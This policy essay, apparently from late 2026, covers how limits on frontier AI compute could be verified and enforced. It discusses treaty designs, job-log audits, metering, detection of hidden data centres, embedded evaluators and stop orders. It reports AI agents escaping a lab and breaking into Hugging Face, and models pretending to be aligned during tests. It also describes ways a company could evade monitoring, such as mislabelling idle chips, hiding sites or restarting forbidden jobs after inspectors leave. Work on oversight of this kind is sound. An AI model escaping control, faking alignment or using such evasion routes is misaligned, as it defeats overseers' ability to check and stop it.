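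The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and the agreement would seek members everywhere. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally whatever other means members chose to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues consider this pressure essential because they expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years without it.

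The draft lets people keep running existing models because it assumes that the halt will come before AI can do much of the work of AI research. That assumption may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues say that if models with this ability already exist, governments must also control inference, by more invasive means. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's improvement, which suggests that a version signed now would need limits on running models as well as caps on training.

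### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, recommends a slowdown with a planned end. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their computing facilities and pause all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together and at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan. In the mid-2030s they pause AI capability at the level of the best human experts to work on alignment, and go further only in 2040. A system of tradable compute allowances limits each country's economic growth to one doubling a year.

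The plan favors this over an indefinite halt because treaties tend to collapse. New START, the nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A long halt also gives secret projects more time. The plan estimates that officials could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about such projects.

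Membership would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Countries with little influence over AI would follow the rules almost as observers, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Frontier companies everywhere would have to publish their research methods, so that no country could build a secret lead, but would keep their model weights private, partly because a secret project could use published weights to catch up.

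If the deal failed, the race would resume with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo thinks the amount of compute might have grown tenfold or even a hundredfold by then. The plan would therefore put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. This would make cheating less attractive, but it would also require both governments to place their most valuable industry within a rival's reach.

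China has a reason to accept such a deal while it is behind, because an enforced tie would improve its position. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan concedes that this reason would weaken if China caught up, although the United States would then have more reason to agree. An American limit that let China catch up before negotiations began could therefore make China harder to persuade.

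Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president can't impose the whole plan alone. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to treaties. The people who wrote the plan put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

### The United States and China in late 2026

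The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not announced a limit. After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments set a November deadline for their next exchange.

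A reporting channel would let one government warn the other if agents escaped from a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July. It could also be an early stage of a larger agreement, since Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures. But it wouldn't restrict how many chips either country uses or what its companies do with them.

Amodei welcomed the channel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls, and that he supports a slowdown only if it does not let China pull ahead. American policy in November followed both parts of that approach, with new restrictions on rented chips coming weeks after the agreement to talk. Kokotajlo thinks a real slowdown would require much closer contact. He imagines hundreds of officials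 on each side working together every day, as Americans and Soviets did during the Second World War while still spying on each other.

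## Metering and records that show whether a limit is kept

Officials who enforce a limit, at home or abroad, need to know what each company's chips have been doing. Lifland divides this into two checks: that a company used its declared compute as it claims, and that it has no undeclared compute. A company's own records help with the first check but little with the second, because a company that hides chips will also leave them out of its records.

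### How one job enters the published totals

Dean and Larsen call the records behind their cap Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. For each job, the company's job database records the chip-hours, the chip type, when it ran, and other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who is responsible | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
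| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The holder of the access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The employee who owns the monitor | Model, tokens, transcript, and the jobs it monitors |

The log links jobs to each other because agents start much of the work. If an employee asks an agent to improve the training software and the agent launches 50 experiments, an auditor can trace all 50 back to that request.

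One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is about 286 chips running nonstop for two weeks. Suppose the job helped to train a more capable model at the company with a million H100-equivalents from the earlier examples. Suppose also, for illustration, that each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s. The job then enters the totals like this:

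1. The company converts the job to a common unit: 96,000 × 2.5 = 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.
2. An AI classifier or a member of staff labels it as capabilities research.
3. The company adds it to the rest of its capabilities research. The fleet can supply 336 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks, so a 15% cap allows 50.4 million. This job uses about 0.5% of that allowance.
4. The company estimates how much of the fleet was idle. If the answer is 7%, all the logged jobs together should come to about 312.5 million hours.
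5. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

In this example, the idle 7% comes to 23.5 million chip-hours every two weeks. If the company wrongly logged those chips as idle, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in six weeks at the chip speed assumed in earlier examples.

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, so a breach that showed up in the records could come to light within a month. Each disclosure would explain the company's method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company had exempted from the cap, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If the company has mislabelled a share f of its exempt research compute, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is

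1 − (1 − f)^30

The chance that a single disclosure includes mislabelled compute is 96% if the company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute, but only 26% if it has mislabelled a hundredth. Even at a hundredth, the 26 disclosures in a year would almost certainly include some. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description, so the auditor should draw the sample and see the code as well.

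Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They would later move the figures to financial disclosures, or to another channel where misreporting brings real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit.

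Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong reason to cheat. With extra auditing measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6% even under that pressure. A law that used such a figure should specify what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the research total, the example company could use 216,000 extra chip-hours a day, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of the whole fleet, the company could use 1.44 million, enough to exceed a 15% cap by 40%.

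### Evidence to compare with the logs

A company's logs contain only what it chose to record. Auditors can also get evidence from suppliers, meters and the machines themselves.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and purchase records | The most computing a company could have done | What the chips did | Yes, for known sites and traceable sales |
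| Electricity use | Roughly how hard a site worked | The purpose of the work | Meters do, but reliable ways to identify jobs from them don't |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips worked together on one training job | Why someone ran a model | Ordinary monitoring does, but devices that rival countries would trust don't |
| Readings from the chips | Which software ran | Anything about chips without the necessary features | Basic versions do, but they may not withstand a hostile state |
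| Re-running a sample of jobs | That a job did what the log says | That no other job ran | Feasible for some jobs, but rival countries have no shared place to do it |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model wrote a reply | Why someone asked for it | Only as a research prototype |

A company's chip count sets the maximum chip-hours it can truthfully log, so the other checks depend on that count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to ensure that none leaves. Suppliers' sales records provide another check because there are few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI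 chips use.

Electricity readings can test the idle figure. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt each. If 70,000 supposedly idle chips were working, the company's sites could draw up to 70 megawatts more than the logs implied. But the whole fleet draws about 1,000 megawatts, and some jobs use more power per chip than others. To spot the difference, an auditor would have to predict how much power the declared jobs should have used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that prediction as an unsolved research problem.

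Network traffic is better for detecting large training runs, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its numbers. For a model with 400 billion numbers, at two bytes per correction, a full set of corrections is 800 gigabytes, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore see promise in giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's code. However, it wouldn't prevent experiments small enough to run on 128 chips.

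Some AI chips already have security features that control which software loads at startup or seal off data during processing. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the clearest view of what chips do. But a government may not trust a foreign supplier's chips, and companies might have to replace chips with weak security.

Another option is to attach a separate device to each chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which an inspector could compare with the declared job. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

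To check a log entry directly, an auditor can re-run part of the job and compare the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because AI calculations involve rounding and can give slightly different results each time. A company might let its auditor do this on the company's premises. Rival governments would want a data centre that both trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

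Cryptography could replace some of this re-running. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The company first computes a mathematical fingerprint of the model, which takes about 39 minutes. It can then issue a proof with a reply, and anyone who has the fingerprint can check the proof in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Under a waiting period, a company could use such proofs to show that an older model had done a piece of research.

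The main obstacle is the compute that the proofs require. Making them took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. If the lower ratio held for all of a company's inference, proving 1% of replies would add 72% to the compute it needed. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1%, and that might be enough if the auditor chose the replies afterwards.

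FlashProve also doesn't fit the way companies run models now. The tests used a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick adapted to whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 replies researchers compared from conventional inference matched the adapted model's top choice at every token. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

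### What the technical surveys conclude

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask how countries could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the model being tested is the one in use. They think countries with the political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. But they say the vast majority of the methods need years of research first.

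Baker and colleagues cover rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Their working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

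A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat every layer in place. The layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, and they don't say how long that will take.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight sets of proposals and ask how small a facility can be before each method fails. They consider only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. They think the regimes they describe for monitored sites and for tracking new chips are already technically sufficient. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous work comes to need less compute.

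Baker and colleagues' confidence about monitored sites depends on inspectors being able to cut the power, as a last resort, if they can't tell what the chips are doing. That would enforce a complete halt, but it is a poor way to enforce a cap that is supposed to let companies keep serving customers. Their doubts about the technical layers therefore matter more for a cap.

The surveys also disagree about whether whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say this is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A secret research programme inside a large American company would probably involve more people with a reason to talk than a military project would.

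Estimates of how soon the tools could be ready vary widely. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that countries can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. But David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. He thinks that if countries signed a treaty to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. He says he isn't an expert, but his assessment fits the surveys.

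This research mainly assumes that the party breaking the limit is a government with excellent hackers. A treaty between rival governments would need equipment that nobody has finished building. A national regulator, however, oversees companies that must keep accounts, buy chips from suppliers under the same law and employ people who can resign. The regulator could therefore start enforcing a cap with logs, invoices, meters and an auditor bound to secrecy, and accept a larger margin of error.

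### Telling research from permitted work

A customer might ask a coding agent to speed up a data-processing program, and an employee of the AI company might ask the same agent to speed up the company's training software. The same model would do nearly the same calculations on the same chips. The two jobs would look the same on a power meter or a network tap, because they differ in who asked and what happens to the result.

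Physical measurements are better at separating training from inference, though this is still difficult if the operator tries to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart think it could become feasible if the operator gave inspectors temporary access to its code, so that they could record what known jobs look like. This would help enforce a limit on training runs, but it would not detect research that agents do through inference. To find that research, an auditor has to use the log's records of users, linked jobs and output that feeds into training.

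A small error rate in classification can produce a large error in the measured total for research. Suppose the example company keeps exactly to a 15% cap. On an average day it uses 3.6 million chip-hours for capabilities research and 18.7 million for permitted work, and the rest of the fleet is idle. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would miss 180,000 chip-hours of research and wrongly count 936,000 chip-hours of permitted work. The measured total would be about 4.36 million, so the company would appear to be 21% over the cap.

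An auditor can correct for the classifier's mistakes by checking a random sample of jobs by hand and estimating how often each kind of mistake occurs. The auditor has to recalculate the correction for every disclosure, because a company that knows what the classifier looks for can change how it describes its research. People should also check the largest jobs individually, since a job of 240,000 hours justifies an afternoon of an auditor's time.

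Developers might also split or modify jobs to stay under a threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist consider how cloud providers could detect this and are fairly optimistic. Splitting is mainly a problem for limits on single training runs. If the auditor classifies each piece correctly, splitting doesn't help a developer get around a cap on total research compute, because the pieces add up to the same number of chip-hours.

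### Sites that nobody has declared

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

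Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, although there were only four smaller ones. They admit that their figure depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If an operator is actively hiding a site, they can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

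Hidden sites are a minor problem for a national cap on the largest companies but a central one for a strict worldwide halt. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could supply 240,000 chip-hours a day, about 7% of the example company's research allowance. It would need more than nine months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But it could reach 10^24 operations, the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow, in about three days. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do so in a month.

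Chip records give a rough idea of how many chips someone could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Better records could probably identify many of the other owners, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. *AI 2040* more optimistically estimates that officials could locate 98.5% of chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the same 20.2 million unlocated.

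Someone evading a limit might instead spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because inspectors who found one site might find evidence there leading to the others. Sites that train a model together have to communicate, which leaves a trail, whereas a single concealed building can keep its traffic inside. The paper's argument therefore conflicts with Koopmanschap and Barten less than it seems to.

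### Trade secrets and users' privacy

An auditor who can read the logs can also learn a company's research plans and see what its customers have written. Published totals reveal little, though a rival might learn something from a sudden change in the share a company devotes to research. Descriptions of randomly chosen projects reveal more, so companies will want to make them vague.

Some customers have agreements that stop the AI company from keeping their conversations. For those customers, Dean and Larsen's log would include the number of tokens but no transcript. The auditor then can't tell whether an account was used to repair a shop's website or to do research that the AI company will later buy. A drafter could preserve most of these customers' privacy by requiring transcripts only from those who sell data, software or research to the company.

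Secrecy between rival countries can prevent any limit from being agreed. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The article warns that AI could worsen this dilemma, because better analysis helps inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

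A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how an inspector might check jobs without seeing them. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If someone later alters the data, its hash will be different.

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and give the inspector only signed hashes of it.
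2. The company keeps the data itself on site.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the company must enter the matching data into a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. The computer gives only the answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the job used an approved model.

The company can't substitute innocent data after the inspector has chosen, because the hashes wouldn't match. It also has to escape detection every time, since the inspector needs to catch it only once. The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In principle, engineers could build it from existing components within weeks or months, but the design still has to withstand criticism on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

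False alarms would be a serious problem for such a system. A hash might fail to match because the company cheated, because the software has a fault, or because a cosmic ray flipped a single bit. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let companies cheat. The draft calls for tests to find out what usually causes false alarms, and for an agreed series of further disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or cheating.

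Critics of *AI 2040* also object that chip controls would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan resembles American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison works well for registering and counting chips but less well for job logs, since a record of someone's conversations with an AI system can reveal far more than a prescription.

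To reduce the risk of abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, which would exclude ordinary users' own machines. They also advise caution with equipment that can switch chips off as well as monitor them, for example by requiring several parties to approve a shutdown.

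## Inspectors, penalties and orders to stop

Meters and logs only provide evidence. Someone independent has to read them, and someone needs the power to make a company stop. By late 2026, outside researchers were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation, but they could not order either company to do anything.

### What an inspectorate needs

An inspector needs a legal right of entry, which Parliament gave Britain's first factory inspectors in 1833. Without that right, the company decides how much the inspector sees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first, and six in all after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review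 that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a company has committed a violation if it refuses entry to inspectors, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and making the refusal itself an offence. The penalty for refusing should be at least as large as the penalty for the breach. Otherwise a guilty company would do better to keep the inspectors out.

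Inspectors need to question staff as well as read logs. A log might record a 240,000-chip-hour job as safety research, but someone who worked on it could explain in a few minutes whether it also improved the next model. Employees will speak more freely if their managers aren't in the room. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

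Unannounced visits are especially useful in computing, because an operator can end a forbidden job in seconds and restart it after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can't tell which jobs are running by looking at the machines, so the visit should begin with a snapshot of the jobs on each group of chips, which they can compare with the log. Evaluators who work at the company every day have less need for surprise, but they need the same right to take snapshots.

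Anthropic lists four conditions for anyone who evaluates frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, access to how it trains and safeguards its models, and freedom to publish. These are sensible conditions for an inspectorate too. But the first two are hard to meet together, because many people with the expertise could probably earn more at the companies they would inspect.

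Inspectors' independence depends largely on who appoints and pays them. If a company hires its own auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. A government could instead collect a levy from the companies, pay the inspectors out of it and decide who inspects whom. If each inspector cost $1 million a year, including equipment and support staff, a hundred would cost $100 million a year. That is about 0.17% of revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion a year.

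Employees may know about a breach that inspectors would never find. Baker and colleagues envisage narrow whistleblower programmes in which staff report confidentially rather than publicly, which would protect both trade secrets and the whistleblower. They also cite press reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. A law would therefore have to cancel any contract that stops staff from talking to inspectors, and prevent companies from taking back shares from staff who talk to them. In April, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a package of AI bills in the House that includes support for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

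### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff may otherwise share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

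Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out a narrowly defined review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators, who will receive more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish.

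Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory.

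At half a day per job and 250 working days a year, six people could examine about 3,000 jobs a year if they did nothing else. That might be enough to enforce a cap on research compute, as long as they examined the largest jobs and a random sample of the rest. Six people would be far too few to follow what thousands of agents were doing.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety risks. The programme's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has agreed different terms with each assessor, mostly more restrictive than Anthropic's terms with METR.

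Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to, and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI must approve in advance the models and documents Transluce sees and the researchers it speaks to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones, which reports these terms, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI, but other observers have made similar complaints.

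Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

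The restrictions may be tolerable in a pilot that studies how models behave, because OpenAI also wants to know whether its safeguards work. In an inspection, the company may have something to hide, so the same restrictions would not be tolerable. If it chose which staff inspectors could meet, it could leave out the engineer who ran the forbidden job.

### Who can compel a company

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

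1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The board committee is a useful addition because it ensures that an auditor's warning reaches people who can overrule the engineers. But the accord doesn't limit how much a company may run its systems, and a company that ignored an auditor would face no legal penalty.

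Congress could make audits compulsory. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier AI, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits. Under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would override only weaker state laws, but she has not yet published the new text.

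An audit law can force a company to open its records, but an auditor who finds a breach cannot stop it. Auditors need a regulator that can act on their findings. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that third-party testing has become normal at the leading laboratories, but nothing ensures that a bad result has consequences.

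Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If necessary, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no limit on running hours or research compute.

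The US government has used trade law to compel one company to act. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" and complains that it offered no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

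That month Trump also signed an order that provides for a federal review of powerful models before release. The review lasts up to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. Like any check tied to release, the review does not cover models used only internally.

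| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspectors | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Nothing | The company decides how much they see |
| White House Accord | The company | Nothing | No common auditor or method |
| Audits required by law | The company, unless the law gives the choice to a regulator | An audit | The auditor can't stop the work |
| European Commission | The Commission | Information, changes to a model, its withdrawal from the EU | Little hold over models kept for internal use |
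| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Withdrawal of a model | No thresholds or intermediate steps |

### Inspection on the nuclear model

A limit that binds several countries needs inspectors whom all of them accept. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that civil nuclear sites match the designs governments submitted, compare nuclear material with the records, and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits.

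Checking building designs would work well for data centres, because the power supply and cooling limit how many chips a site can run. If the plans for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents show a supply of 30 megawatts instead of the roughly 10 it needs, inspectors should ask what the other 20 are for before construction begins. They could also check whether the network would let all the chips work together on one training run.

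Cameras at the doors and loading bays would show whether chips arrived or left, but not what the chips did. Inspectors can reweigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a chip looks the same after a month of forbidden research as after a month of answering customers. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend much more on job logs than the IAEA does on paperwork, and would have to collect them continuously.

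The IAEA also can't force its way into a country or fine a government. It reports violations to its board of governors, which can refer them to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so this route would fail against the two countries that matter most for AI. An AI agency would need a penalty that members could impose without the Council, such as refusing to sell chips to a country that turned inspectors away. Even that would be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

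### When a fine is too small

Suppose inspectors visit a company four times a year, and each visit has a 30% chance of finding a breach. All four visits miss it with a probability of 0.7^4, or 24%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − 0.7^4 = 76%

If p is the chance of detection, F the fine and G what the company gains from the breach, a fine deters a company that cares only about money when

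p × F > G

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $60 billion could gain $5 billion by breaking a limit. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum rate, would be $1.8 billion. Given the 76% chance of detection, the expected fine is about $1.4 billion, which leaves the company with an expected net gain of $3.6 billion.

More visits wouldn't deter the company, because even if inspectors were certain to find the breach, the fine would be $1.8 billion against a gain of $5 billion. With a 76% chance of detection, a fine alone would have to be about $6.6 billion, or 11% of turnover, to deter it. The table compares this with other penalties.

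| Penalty on detection | Expected cost | Does it deter a gain of $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.4 billion | No |
| Fine of 11% of turnover | $5.0 billion | Barely |
| Fine of 3% and 30 days without any sales | $5.1 billion | Yes |
| Fine of 3% and loss of the whole gain | $5.2 billion | Yes |

Suspension works because the company takes in about $164 million a day, so it would lose $4.9 billion of revenue in 30 days. Cruise also lost far more from its suspension in California than from its fine. But a complete suspension also punishes customers, who have done nothing wrong and may run hospitals or payment systems on the company's models.

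A regulator can avoid much of that harm by taking away what the company gained from the breach instead. If the company used forbidden research to build a new model, the regulator could bar that model and let the company keep selling its older ones. The regulator could also halt the company's capabilities research for as long as the breach lasted, which would remove at least part of any lead it had gained. Neither remedy is complete, because engineers will remember what they learned and the company may have earned money before anyone found out.

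The 76% figure also assumes that each visit's chance of finding a breach is independent of earlier visits, which may be too optimistic. Suppose that half of all breaches happen on sites or in accounts that inspectors never see, while each visit has a 60% chance of finding any of the rest. A single visit still has a 30% chance of finding a breach, on average. But four visits find only 49% of breaches, because repeating the same inspection doesn't help with the hidden half. Inspectors should therefore vary their methods, for example by examining logs on one visit and interviewing staff or checking suppliers' invoices on the next.

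Quarterly visits may also be too slow, since a breach that starts just after one can run for three months before anybody looks. No fine will deter a company that expects to have a permanent lead over its rivals by then. For the largest breaches, inspectors have to be able to stop the work while it is happening.

### How a stop order would work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed American attempt to create such a power. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

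The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models. In an emergency, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
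3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. Officials check this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
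6. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

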